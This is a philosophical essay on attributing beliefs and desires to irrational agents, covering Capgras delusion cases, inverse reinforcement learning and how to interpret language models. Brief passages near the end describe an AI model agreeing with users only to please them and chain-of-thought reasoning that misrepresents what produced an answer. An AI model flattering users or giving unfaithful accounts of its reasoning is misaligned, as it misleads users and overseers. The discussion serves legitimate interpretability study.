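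Gibson objects to the requirement that the parts be rational at all. He uses the psychologists' notion of a module, roughly any component of the mind that they can isolate by its function. His example is a module based on Freud's *id*, the part of the personality that Freud thought seeks immediate satisfaction. Freud believed that a hungry baby at first hallucinates being fed. A module that worked like this would make wishes seem fulfilled, regardless of the evidence. Gibson argues that even if Freud was wrong, if such a module is even scientifically possible, we cannot know in advance that every mind must be rational.

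Gibson rejects the reply that norms of rationality apply to people and not to their components, though we don't call the visual system irrational when a straight stick looks bent in water. Davidson can hardly use this reply, since he requires the parts to be largely rational. He could say instead that we can identify the module's states as wishes only through their connections with the rest of the person. The baby cries when it is hungry and calms down when someone feeds it. If so, Gibson's example counts against Davidson's requirement on the parts, but it doesn't show that a whole mind could work like the module.

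### Fragments, and how many to allow

Philosophers have also divided the mind to explain inconsistencies that desire doesn't cause. In "Logic for Equivocators" (1982), David Lewis recalled once believing that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He suggested that his beliefs were divided into overlapping fragments, and that different fragments guided him in different situations. When he put the fragments together, he changed his mind about the directions.

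More recently, Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo have described people's information as available for some tasks but not others. Someone who cannot think of an English word ending in "mt" may agree at once that "dreamt" is one. Like Lewis, she has failed to use something she knows, without deceiving herself or ignoring a principle.

Consistency alone does not limit the number of fragments, because an interpreter can make any collection of beliefs consistent by giving each belief its own fragment, as long as no single belief contradicts itself. Suppose a man answers the same ten unrelated yes-or-no questions every day, and his answers change from one day to the next. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sets of answers, and each is consistent because the questions are unrelated. An interpreter who gave him a fragment for each set, with a different one in control whenever his answers changed, could call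 him consistent whatever he said, but she could not predict what he would say the next day.

Holism rules out a fragment that contains only one belief, but it doesn't rule out the 1,024 fragments, because they could share all the man's other beliefs. A better test is whether the interpreter can predict which fragment will guide him. Lewis might have relied on one fragment when walking down Nassau Street and another when taking the train. Carlos might be confident when he talks to friends and fearful when his instructor mentions a practice test. In each case, two fragments and a rule about when each is active would let the interpreter predict many answers. If she has to add a fragment after almost every answer, she is only recording what the man said.

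An interpretationist can conclude that such a man has no beliefs about the ten questions. A representationalist can say that he may have stored an answer to each one, but that something other than his beliefs determines what he says.

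## A patient who says his wife is an impostor

After a car crash, Alan Davies, a teacher in Britain, became convinced that the crash had killed his wife Christine and that the woman living with him was an impostor. He had no obvious motive for believing this, unlike Carlos, who had one for believing that he would pass his driving test. Ellis and Lewis (2001) report that Davies felt uncomfortable with the woman and successfully sued the other driver for the distress.

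Psychiatrists call this the Capgras delusion, after one of the two French doctors who described a case in 1923. Their patient thought doubles had replaced her husband, her children and her neighbours, and that her husband's doubles had changed eighty times. Philosophers disagree about whether such patients believe what they say. If they do, a person can hold a belief against overwhelming evidence and do very little to act on it. Otherwise, we need another account of what they sincerely say.

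### DS and his parents

*Capgras syndrome* (Hirstein and Ramachandran, 1997) describes DS, a 30-year-old Brazilian who had spent three weeks in a coma after a traffic accident. Over the next year he recovered much of his speech and intelligence, and a short test of his mental abilities showed no obvious problems. But he said that his father was an impostor and, less firmly, that his mother was too. He said the man looked exactly like his father and was "a nice guy". He was surprised that anyone would want to pretend to be his father, and suggested that his father might have hired the man to take care of DS and pay his bills.

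On the telephone, DS never took his parents for impostors. He also had no trouble recognising other people he knew. But when the researchers showed him a photograph of himself with a moustache, he said it was another DS.

His father eventually tried a trick. He walked into DS's room, announced that he had sent the impostor to China, and said he was the real father. DS accepted this and told the researchers that the other man had gone back to China. A week later, DS said the impostor had returned.

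DS was more clear-headed than many patients. Currell, Werbeloff and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive neuropsychiatric analysis of an additional large Capgras delusion case series*, searched the records of a mental health service in North London and found 34 people with the delusion. Clinicians had noted other delusions in 25 of them and disordered thinking in 13.

### The missing response to familiar faces

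In 1990 the psychologists Hadyn Ellis and Andrew Young suggested that the Capgras delusion is roughly the reverse of prosopagnosia, or face blindness. People with prosopagnosia cannot say whose face they are looking at, but some of them still sweat slightly more when the face is familiar. Ellis and Young predicted that Capgras patients would recognise faces but lack this bodily response.

In *Reduced autonomic responses to faces in Capgras delusion* (1997), Ellis, Young and colleagues tested this by measuring skin conductance, which rises with small amounts of sweat. They compared five Capgras patients with five other psychiatric patients on similar drugs and five members of the public. Both comparison groups responded more strongly to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones, but the Capgras patients did not. They responded normally to tones, so they were not simply less responsive to everything.

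Hirstein and Ramachandran tested DS in three sessions and compared him with six students. Five of the students responded significantly more to familiar faces, but DS never did. With so few photographs, his results varied a lot. In the first session his average response was higher for familiar faces (0.12 microsiemens against 0.03), and in the third it was higher for unfamiliar ones (0.72 against 0.46). Neither difference was statistically significant.

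These studies are small, but they support Ellis and Young's prediction. Their theory has more trouble explaining patients who think that impostors have replaced strangers, since people don't expect to feel warmth toward strangers. One of the London patients said that impostors had replaced the population of Great Britain.

Even where the theory applies, it doesn't explain why DS fails to conclude that this is his father and that he no longer feels the warmth. Hirstein and Ramachandran raise this question themselves. Other people with similar brain damage, who probably have the same experience, do not develop the delusion. Many psychologists therefore think that patients who do develop it must also have a second problem, in how they evaluate explanations.

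The psychologist Max Coltheart and his colleagues argued in 2010 that it is reasonable for a patient to adopt the impostor hypothesis, because it explains his experience so well, and that his mistake is to keep it as contrary evidence accumulates. Ryan McKay objected that the hypothesis is too improbable to begin with. Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, shows why. Suppose a husband thinks the odds that an identical-looking impostor has replaced his wife are one to a million. Suppose also that an impostor would certainly leave him cold, while his wife would do so one time in a thousand. When he looks at her and feels nothing, he should multiply the odds by 1 ÷ 1/1,000, or 1,000:

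1/1,000,000 × 1,000 = 1/1,000.

He should still think it a thousand times more likely that she is his wife. If he knows that he has had a head injury, the impostor hypothesis is even less likely, because the injury could explain why he feels nothing when he sees his real wife.

An interpreter who follows the principle of humanity can therefore imagine lacking the feeling and understand why the thought of an impostor occurs to the patient. She will find it much harder to imagine accepting that thought.

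### Reasons to deny that he believes it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009) sets out three common arguments that delusions are not beliefs. Beliefs fit with a person's other beliefs, respond to evidence and guide action, and delusions often seem to do none of these. One woman said in a single interview that her husband had died four years earlier and that he was a patient in her hospital. Some Capgras patients worry about a missing spouse but cooperate or even flirt with the supposed impostor. Bortolotti's *In Defence of Modest Doxasticism About Delusions* (2011) mentions that a man with this delusion may do nothing to get his original wife back.

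Philosophers who find these arguments convincing have to say what the patient is doing instead. Gregory Currie thinks the patient is imagining that his wife is an impostor and mistakes this for believing it. We don't expect what someone imagines to be consistent with his beliefs, so this would explain the conflict. But people who only imagine a threat don't usually rearrange their lives around it. Bortolotti points out that people with delusions of persecution move house and change jobs to escape their supposed enemies, or cut off their families to protect them from interference. Currie's account is more plausible for patients whose delusion makes little difference to what they do.

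The psychiatrist Germán Berrios went further and called delusions "empty speech acts" with no meaning. This view is hard to apply to DS, who answered questions about the impostor and offered an explanation of who was paying him.

A charitable interpreter might instead suspect that by "my father" DS now means something like "the man who looks like my father and makes me feel at home", but his other remarks count against this. When he said that his father might have hired the impostor, he was clearly talking about a particular man who could employ people and pay bills. He also used "my father" for the right man on the telephone. An interpreter who gave the phrase a new meaning would have to misinterpret these remarks, much as Kurt's interpreter would have to misinterpret his if she took "Schnee" to mean grass.

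Eric Schwitzgebel, an American philosopher, thinks that some delusions are partly beliefs. On his view, to believe something is to have a range of dispositions to act, feel and think, and a person may have only some of them. For example, a patient may say that the nurses are poisoning him but still eat their food. Schwitzgebel compares asking whether the patient believes this to asking whether a man who is five foot eleven is tall, since it is sometimes better to give the details than to answer yes or no.

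### Bortolotti's reply

In *Delusions and Other Irrational Beliefs* (2009), the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti argued that these tests exclude too much, because many ordinary beliefs also fail them. David Lewis's beliefs about Nassau Street and the railway were inconsistent. A scientist may dismiss evidence against her own theory that she would accept against a rival's. Hypocrites don't act on the principles they profess, and superstitious people often fail to act on their superstitions. Bortolotti thinks it is a double standard to say that all of these people have beliefs but deny that deluded patients do, when the patients fail the tests in the same ways.

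Her argument will not persuade someone who is willing to apply the strict standard to everyone. As Bortolotti reports, the philosopher Maura Tumulty is tempted to say that neither deluded patients nor ordinary people who break these norms fully believe what they claim to. This view is consistent, but it implies that a scientist who defends her theory for thirty years does not quite believe it, even though her stubbornness is a sign that she believes it firmly.

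Bortolotti also argues that patients often fail to act for reasons unrelated to whether they believe the delusion. Schizophrenia can reduce motivation and flatten emotion, and many patients are also depressed. Other patients do act on their delusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who thought he had a second head, belonging to his wife's gynaecologist, and shot at it. Some people who believe they are dead stop eating.

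Whether inaction is strange depends on what else the patient believes. DS had little reason to search for his father, since he could talk to him on the telephone, or to call the police about a nice man whom his father might be paying. Of the 34 patients in London, 14 thought that the impostor meant harm and six were verbally hostile. Clinicians had recorded no physical violence, although earlier case reports had described Capgras patients as often violent. If the other 20 patients did not fear the impostor, their inaction would not be surprising. The man who flirts with his wife's replacement and never looks for his wife is harder to explain this way.

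### Failing several tests at once

An opponent can accept that a state may fail any one of these tests and still be a belief, but deny that it can fail all three. A chair can lack a back, or arms, or legs, but something with none of a chair's usual parts is probably not a chair. Bortolotti herself says that delusions are typically more irrational than other beliefs, or irrational in more ways. The chapter *Delusion and Rationality* similarly argues that delusions are beliefs, but abnormally irrational ones that violate norms of both evidence and consistency.

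But some ordinary beliefs fail all three tests too. *What makes delusions pathological?* (2017) observes that on Bortolotti's account, superstitions tend to be incoherent, resistant to evidence and at odds with behaviour, like delusions of persecution. So the number of tests a state fails does not separate delusions from beliefs. The post also objects that if delusions and superstitions break the same norms, those norms cannot explain what makes delusions pathological. Bortolotti accepts this and looks for the difference in how badly delusions affect people's wellbeing and relationships.

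The remaining issue is how severe the failure is. Bortolotti wants to show that there is no necessary connection between rationality and belief, but her comparison with superstition doesn't show this. A superstitious man who won't book a room on the thirteenth floor still knows what floors are and avoids the one he fears, so he fails each test only in part.

Bortolotti's own account of belief seems to require something similar. She says that a person believes something if he endorses it, and that he usually shows this by saying it with conviction, giving reasons for it and acting on it when it matters. The reasons can be bad but, as Tumulty points out, Bortolotti allows that someone who gives reasons badly enough is not giving reasons at all. If DS had said that his father was an impostor because seven is a prime number, and had answered every other question in the same way, it would be hard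 to say what he was endorsing. Bortolotti is therefore closer to graded charity than she says.

She also finds Schwitzgebel's view plausible and agrees that some poorly endorsed delusions are borderline cases of belief, so the two differ less than it first appears. One of her objections is that courts and doctors need to know whether a patient believes something, and "partly" is not a useful answer. That practical need doesn't make the patient's state of mind any more definite. DS asserted his delusion firmly and reasoned from it, so it seems right to say simply that he believed it.

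### Whether delusions respond to evidence

Some philosophers cite patients' resistance to evidence to argue that delusions are not beliefs, while others cite it to argue that beliefs need not respond to evidence. Both groups assume that patients cannot respond to evidence about their delusions. Flores (2021) rejects this assumption in *Delusional Evidence-Responsiveness*. She argues that patients have this capacity, even if something else, such as a strong motive, often stops them from using it.

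Flores goes further in *Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?* and argues that nobody can believe something without this capacity. If she is right on both points, belief does require a kind of rationality that delusions have.

Jakob Hohwy and Vivek Rajan compared delusions to optical illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal however often one measures them. Bortolotti replies that patients do sometimes revise their delusions, though slowly and with difficulty. There is some evidence that talking therapy helps when patients also take effective medication, but she does not consider it conclusive. In 2002, one patient with paranoid delusions published an account of a four-step method for questioning, arguing against and replacing them.

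DS also changed his mind when his father told him about China, although his father's face presumably gave him no more feeling than before. The Müller-Lyer illusion is different, because the lines still look unequal after someone says they are equal. But DS's father persuaded him by accepting the story of the impostor, and the change lasted only about a week. The episode shows that DS could respond to what people told him, though it doesn't show that he could weigh the evidence that there had never been an impostor.

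Flores's distinction between having a capacity and using it makes her view harder to test. If a patient never gives up his delusion, someone can always say he had the capacity but something blocked it. That claim is informative only if there is separate evidence of the obstacle, such as the patient becoming more open to argument when he is less afraid.

### One severe failure and much ordinary sense

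Bortolotti (2005) argues in *Delusions and the Background of Rationality* that deluded people are a counterexample to Davidson, because they have beliefs we can use to explain what they do but lack the rational background he thought irrationality requires. However, DS does seem to have this background. He knew what his father looked like, understood that people need a motive to impersonate someone, and suggested a sensible one. His doctors could identify his delusion because so much else that he said made sense.

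The London patients are a harder test, since most had several delusions and more than a third had disordered thinking. Their doctors could still record who each patient thought had been replaced by an impostor. The records don't show how much of the patients' other thinking was sound, so they neither establish nor rule out massive irrationality.

Doctors also rely on a patient's ordinary sense when they assess whether he can make his own decisions. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 directs them to ask whether he can understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate a decision. Banner (*Judging by a Different Standard?*, 2010) argues that these questions are not enough, because a patient can reason logically from a delusion to a disastrous choice. Doctors also have to judge whether his reasons are ones a person could recognisably have, and Banner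 thinks they can do this only against a background of beliefs they share with him.

A delusion does not automatically remove a person's ability to make decisions. Suppose a man who thinks his wife is an impostor needs a hernia operation. If he knows what the surgeon will do and can compare the risks with his current pain, his delusion is no reason to overrule him. But if he then refuses to go home because he thinks an impostor lives there, his decision depends on the delusion, and his good sense about the operation doesn't show that he can weigh this choice as well.

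## A program that infers goals from imperfect choices

Doctors who assess a deluded patient already know a good deal about what people want and how they usually go about getting it. A computer program that has only a record of someone's choices lacks this knowledge. Computer scientists call inferring a person's goals from such a record inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the program learns to collect as much reward as it can. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program starts with a person's behaviour and tries to infer the reward function behind it.

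In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assumed that the behaviour was optimal. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes their two reasons for inferring rewards: to model how people and animals learn, and to build machines that act well in a particular setting. A reward function is often a much shorter description of a task than a list of the expert's moves. It can also apply to new situations, so a self-driving car that has inferred what good drivers care about can use this on an unfamiliar road.

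Since people make mistakes, many later programs assume only that a person chooses better options more often than worse ones, which is a mathematical version of a principle of charity.

### Cake and salad

Suppose a diner picks cake over salad nine times in ten. A common rule for noisy choice gives

P(cake) = 1/(1 + exp(−*b* × *d*)),

where *d* is how much more she values cake than salad and *b* is how reliably she pursues what she values. If *b* is 0, she picks at random. If *b* is large, she nearly always takes the option she values more. Setting P(cake) to 0.9 gives *b* × *d* = ln 9, or about 2.2, so her choices fix the product of the two numbers but neither number separately.

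| *b* | *d* | What the diner is like |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | She values cake more and usually takes what she values |
| 2 | 1.1 | She has a weaker preference for cake but pursues it more reliably |
| −1 | −2.2 | She values salad more and usually takes what she values less |

She may also have no preference, only a habit of taking cake nine times in ten. The formula doesn't allow for this, because it gives a probability of one half when *d* is 0. An observer who suspects a habit needs a different rule for how she chooses.

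More choices of the same kind don't help us decide between *b* = 1 and *b* = −1. If she also picks salad over soup three times in four, *b* × *d* for that pair is ln 3, or about 1.1. The formula then predicts that she will pick cake over soup about 96 per cent of the time. If she does, this supports the formula, but someone who ranked the three dishes in the opposite order and usually took the worse one would make the same choices.

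Habits are easier to test. Suppose the cake is always the nearest dish, and the diner takes it at 90 per cent of meals. At some meals she takes the nearest dish without thinking, and at the others she follows the formula with *b* = 1. If she acts from habit at 70 per cent of meals, she takes cake at 20 of the remaining 30 per cent, so she prefers cake (*d* ≈ 0.7). If she acts from habit at 85 per cent, she takes cake at only 5 of the remaining 15 per cent, so she prefers salad (*d* ≈ −0.7). A modest mistake about her habits reverses the preference we attribute to her. We can check by putting the salad nearest. She should then take cake at 20 per cent of meals in the first case, at 5 per cent in the second, and still at 90 per cent if she has no such habit. But to infer her preferences from this, we have to assume that *b* is positive when she does think.

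### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which includes all her biases and turns what she wants into choices. Her policy is what she would do in every situation. They assume the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching her for longer cannot help.

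Their theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = π. This holds because one possible planner produces π whatever the reward. The diner's choices are therefore compatible with her wanting cake, wanting salad or wanting to be struck by lightning. A robot that tried to help her without further assumptions could do great harm. Whatever it did, it would fall short of the best result under some reward function by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

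Scientists often have many theories that fit their data, and they prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that this remedy fails here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the diner takes cake every day except Friday, when she takes salad. Three odd explanations fit:

- She wants nothing, and her planner follows this rule regardless.
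- She wants only to do what the rule says at each moment, and she always does what she wants most.
- She wants only to break the rule, and she always does what she wants least.

A program for any of these is only a few lines longer than a program for the rule itself. No explanation can be much shorter than the rule, because applying the planner to the reward function produces the rule. So all three are close to the simplest possible explanation. A similar argument applies to reversed goals. We can take any sensible account of what the diner wants and how she chooses, reverse all her values, and suppose that she pursues the opposite of what she values. The new account is barely longer than the original, since the changes add little more than two minus signs.

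These results hold for programming languages that can express such steps briefly. One could invent a language in which the sensible explanation was a single character, but that would build the desired answer into the language.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is *more* complex than the odd ones, partly because a full account of a person's mistakes has to include the many details of human biases. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

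However, an explanation can be long and still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour. If the diner's brain really works by weighing goals, the shortest program for her choices may contain those goals, and the odd explanations would be slightly longer because they would have to contain that program too. Even a slight difference could matter, because on a standard way of turning length into probability, each extra binary digit halves the probability, so ten extra digits make an explanation about a thousand times less likely. But differences this small depend on the choice of programming language, and we can't use simplicity to choose the language. The objection therefore shows only that simplicity might favour the sensible explanation.

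The theorem is about behaviour and leaves open what an observer could learn by looking inside the person. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one hand could beat hers, but Bob has been betting as if he holds it. She calls his bet. She may want to win the money and be going by the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be going by his confidence. For this hand, the two goals are opposites. If we could read the procedure she follows, we could see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But we would still have to know which parts of the procedure represent the cards and which represent Bob, and this is hard to establish in a human brain.

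Asking Alice what she wants would not avoid the theorem, because her answer is also behaviour. A program can use her answer only if it assumes that she usually tells the truth.

### Modelling the biases or learning them

Researchers had tried to allow for particular biases before the theorem. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that infers a person's preferences together with her false beliefs and her weakness for immediate rewards. The program divides the value of a reward by 1 + *kt*, where *t* is the delay and *k* measures her impatience. With *k* = 1 and *t* in days, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so she takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth about 3.2 and $110 in 31 days about 3.4, so she would rather wait for the larger sum, until day 30 comes and she prefers the $100.

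Suppose someone walks to lunch three times and ends up at a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A program that ignores temptation would infer that she prefers doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' program gave a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, because on one walk she was apparently heading there when she came close to the doughnuts. The researchers also showed 120 people earlier walks that suggested a preference for the café, then asked them to explain walks like these. The participants rated explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it highest. The program therefore attributes errors that people find familiar, as the principle of humanity recommends. It cannot attribute a perverse preference for the worse option, because its measure of reliability, unlike *b* in the cake example, cannot go below zero, which represents random choice.

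Familiar errors can make a person easier to interpret. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a choice near a dangerous hole. A rational agent moves away from the hole whatever it wants, so its move reveals nothing about its goals. An overoptimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the reward it values more. An observer who knows the agent is overoptimistic can then infer which reward it prefers.

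Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn them from data. They simulated twelve kinds of agent moving around a grid, some short-sighted, overconfident or prone to temptation. They trained a neural network to learn how the agents planned, then used it to infer what each agent wanted. Finally, they calculated how much reward a perfect plan for the inferred goals would earn under the agent's real goals.

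| What the program assumed | Share of possible reward, average of all agents | Moves predicted in new layouts, for a perfectly rational agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is optimal | 67% | 61% |
| The agent is noisily optimal | 80% | 60% |
| The agent's goals are known for some tasks | 90% | 62% |
| The agent is close to optimal | 86% | 64% |
| Neither known goals nor near-optimality | 3% | 72% |

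Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but Shah and colleagues found that the neural network's own inaccuracy outweighed this benefit. The last row is more important for philosophy because it shows that, without an assumption about goals or competence, the program predicted the agent's moves best but got the agent's goals almost entirely wrong.

Dennett and Grandy recommend attributing the beliefs and desires that best predict what someone will do. In this experiment, following that advice would have meant attributing the wrong goals, as the researchers could tell because they had programmed the real ones. An interpretationist might reply that the test was too narrow, since the new layouts changed only the walls, and that the right interpretation would predict best over a wider range of situations. But testing more situations cannot rule out an interpretation that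 reverses both the goals and the planning, because it makes the same predictions as the right one in every situation.

### Wrong models of human choice

More recent work has examined what happens when a program's model of human choice is slightly wrong. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) reports that Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate proved that a wrong model almost always leads to the wrong reward function. It also reports that when actions can vary continuously, as in steering, an arbitrarily small error in the model can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. These results concern what can happen, so they don't show that ordinary errors usually do much damage. The diner's habit is a simple example of how an error in the model can lead to the wrong inference.

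*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes a simulated driver with limited attention. The researchers generated 100 drives and looked for a reward function that would explain them on the assumption that the driver noticed everything. They could not capture the behaviour, even when they also adjusted the driver's assumed randomness and patience. A poor fit can therefore count against a particular assumption about how someone chooses, provided that the alternatives are limited. If the researchers had allowed any planner, they could have made any reward function fit.

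An expert may also have known something that the record leaves out. A doctor might withhold a drug because a patient looks frail, although nobody wrote this down. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) calculate the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions look optimal. The method is very charitable, and Gellner would have complained that it can excuse anyone. But if a small change makes sense of the doctor's decisions, she probably saw something that the record lacks. A mistake is more likely if the change is so large that the record would describe a very different patient.

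Other researchers drop different assumptions. *More Than Irrational* (2025) explains apparently irrational choices by imperfect memory, but its model of memory is probably too simple for real people. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) allows for someone who is still learning how to get what she wants, such as a newcomer to a restaurant who orders salad for a week before she discovers the cake. Most earlier work assumed that a person's way of choosing stayed the same.

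### Does the theorem support the constitutive reading?

The program has to work out both what the diner wants and how she chooses, just as Davidson's interpreter has to work out both Kurt's beliefs and his meanings from the sentences he accepts. Supposing that she values salad but reliably takes cake is like supposing that "Es regnet" means that the sun is shining and that Kurt is always wrong about the weather. In both cases, one mistake offsets the other, so the two together fit the evidence as well as the correct interpretation does.

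Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions about what others want and how sensibly they act, since we often agree about who is being irrational. These assumptions cannot come from observing behaviour alone, but it doesn't follow that they are part of what having a goal *is*. The constitutive reading also requires the interpretationist premise that only behaviour determines what someone wants. Alice's case counts against that premise, because there seems to be a fact about whether she is after the money, and that fact depends on how she reached her decision.

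The assumption can also be about goals instead of rationality. If we somehow knew that the diner valued salad more by 2.2, her choices would imply that *b* is −1, meaning that she reliably defeats her own aims. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, knowing some of the agents' goals worked slightly better than assuming the agents were nearly optimal. But all the agents were fairly competent, so the experiment didn't test whether the program could recognise one that reliably defeats its own aims.

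A defender of the constitutive reading can ask how we could know a person's goals without assuming that the person pursues them fairly well. Our main evidence that people want food and dislike pain is that they seek food and avoid pain. Biology might provide independent evidence, since creatures that wanted to starve would not have survived. But it could only be a rough guide because, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, human goals differ from what evolution favors.

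The theorem is also a problem for the methodological reading, which holds that evidence can override charity. Observed choices can do this for a single bias, as when we move the salad. But they can't override the general assumption that people mostly pursue what they value, because every record of choices is compatible with it. Someone who thinks this assumption could turn out to be false needs another kind of evidence, presumably about what happens inside people's heads.

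In *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, Elliott (2021) defends Lewis's claim that even if a person is perfectly rational, their choices and sensory evidence fit many different sets of beliefs and desires. Ramsey's method seems to show that choices can settle what someone believes and wants, but it takes for granted how the person understands the options. For example, an experimenter who offers $1,000 if it rains assumes that the person takes the bet to be about rain. Because Lewis thought rationality was not enough to settle what a person thinks, he added limits on what people can believe and want.

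Lewis also came to identify beliefs and desires by what a physical state typically does in a population rather than in one individual. Suppose a certain brain state leads most people to take salad. If the diner is in that state but unusual wiring makes her take cake, Lewis can say that she wants salad and acts against her desire. He could not say this of a whole population like her, because a state that led nearly everyone to take cake would be a desire for cake.

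## A language model that gives inconsistent answers

The diner took cake nine times in ten, so an observer had a steady pattern to explain. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can be harder to interpret. Suppose a woman asks one whether most people benefit from multivitamins, and it says yes. She then starts a new conversation and asks whether multivitamins do nothing for most people, and it says yes again.

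Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, then train it further to produce replies that people rate highly. To reply, the model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the program picks one, usually with some randomness. The same question can therefore get different answers, and rewording it can change the probabilities. Some people think the models have human-like capacities, while others think they do only shallow pattern matching. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces this dispute to deeper disagreements about what language and cognition are.

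### Four descriptions of the same answers

An interpreter could describe the model in at least four ways, and each leads her to expect something different if she keeps asking.

| Description | What she should find |
|---|---|
| It has a belief and sometimes errs | Most answers fit one opinion, whatever the wording, and the exceptions are scattered or follow a known bias |
| Its belief depends on the context | It keeps to one answer within a conversation and draws conclusions from it, but may give another answer in a different conversation |
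| It plays different characters | Many answers change together when the prompt suggests a different speaker, such as a doctor or a vitamin salesman |
| It has no belief on the matter | Its answers follow the wording and don't help her predict what else it will say |

Two yeses to opposite questions don't rule out a belief. Suppose the model has a degree of belief of 0.7 that most people benefit, and also tends to agree with whatever anyone asks. A simple formula for its answers is

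P(yes) = 1/(1 + exp(−(*a* + *b* × *L*))),

where *a* is its tendency to agree, *b* is how strongly its belief affects its answers, and *L* is the natural logarithm of the odds it gives to the claim in the question. The odds are 0.7 to 0.3, so *L* is about 0.85 for "most people benefit" and −0.85 for the opposite claim. If *a* and *b* are both 1, the model says yes to the first question 86 per cent of the time and to the second 54 per cent of the time. In two separate conversations, it will say yes to both about 46 per cent of the time.

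If the model has no belief about multivitamins, *b* is 0. It then says yes to each question 73 per cent of the time, and to both 53 per cent of the time. One pair of answers hardly helps us tell these two models apart, but asking each question a hundred times would. Even then, the difference might come from a quirk of the wording, so the interpreter should also try other questions, such as whether someone on a tight budget should keep buying the pills.

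An interpreter who attributes different characters to the model, such as a doctor and a salesman, faces the same problem as one who divides a person's beliefs into fragments. Attributing characters helps her only if she can predict which prompts will produce which character.

### Interpretation from the inside

Davidson and Dennett interpret a subject from its behaviour, whereas Lewis let Karl's interpreter use every physical fact about him. The philosopher of mind David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, adapts Lewis's version to computers. His interpreter has to work out a model's beliefs and goals from its structure, internal activity, inputs and outputs, history and the relevant facts about its environment. Lewis did not regard his own problem as a real-life task, because nobody knows that much about a human being, but researchers can know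 nearly all of these facts about a language model.

A model that answers yes to both the claim about multivitamins and its opposite might internally mark the claim as true and agree with the opposite only to please the user. Another model might have no such mark and respond only to the wording. Even if the two models gave the same answers to every question, Chalmers's interpreter could find that only the first model has a belief.

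Chalmers's long-term aim is what he calls thought logging, a running record of a system's attitudes. In his example, a chess program's log would show the goal of winning, a judgement with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. He thinks that existing methods have made only partial progress towards this:

- A probe is a small program that researchers train to read a fact off a model's internal activity. Kenneth Li and colleagues used probes on a network that had learned the board game Othello, and could tell which squares held black or white pieces. When they changed the activity that stood for a black piece on a certain square to the activity for a white one, the network's moves changed to suit.
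- Kevin Meng and colleagues located activity that a model relied on to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and edited the model so that it said Rome. The edited model also told people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But when a prompt began "Rome has a tower called", it did not go on to name the Eiffel Tower.
- Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks like a ready-made log. Chalmers warns that this reasoning often misrepresents what led to the answer.

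The edited model answers inconsistently across wordings, so examining a model's internals can raise the original problem again. Researchers also need a theory of what makes an internal state represent one thing rather than another. Chalmers says most theories appeal to the information a state carries, to how the system uses it, or to both. On one view of the second kind, a system desires an outcome, roughly, when it acts in ways that would bring about that outcome if its beliefs were true. Chalmers thinks some principle like this is plausibly part of what belief and desire are.

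So Chalmers keeps a small part of the constitutive reading. His interpreter still has to find actions that make sense in light of beliefs and goals, but she doesn't have to find the system largely rational. Internal evidence may also help with Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, that any record of choices fits any goal. But it can help only if the theory of representation is right, since the interpreter needs that theory to work out what the internal activity represents.

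According to Chalmers, if a model consistently gives the same answer on some issue, that suggests it has a belief, whether true or false. If its answer depends on the prompt, it seems to make different judgements at different times and to have no stable belief. He compares this with Schwitzgebel's cases of people who only partly believe something.

He also tries to avoid the question of whether these systems have minds. We can say that a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70 without crediting it with mental states. Researchers can study a language model's attitudes in this thin sense, though someone who wants to know whether it *really* believes anything will have to return to that question.

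### Four standards for a belief-like representation

When a probe seems to have found where a model marks claims as true, we can still ask whether that representation counts as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four tests for this, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

- Accuracy: the representation should mostly mark true claims as true, on subjects where we would expect the model to know the answer.
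- Coherence: it should be roughly consistent, should work for combinations of claims as well as single ones, and should stay the same when we reword a claim.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading it should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model should rely on it to decide what to say. If researchers flip the mark on "umbrellas keep people dry", for example, the model should give worse advice about rain.

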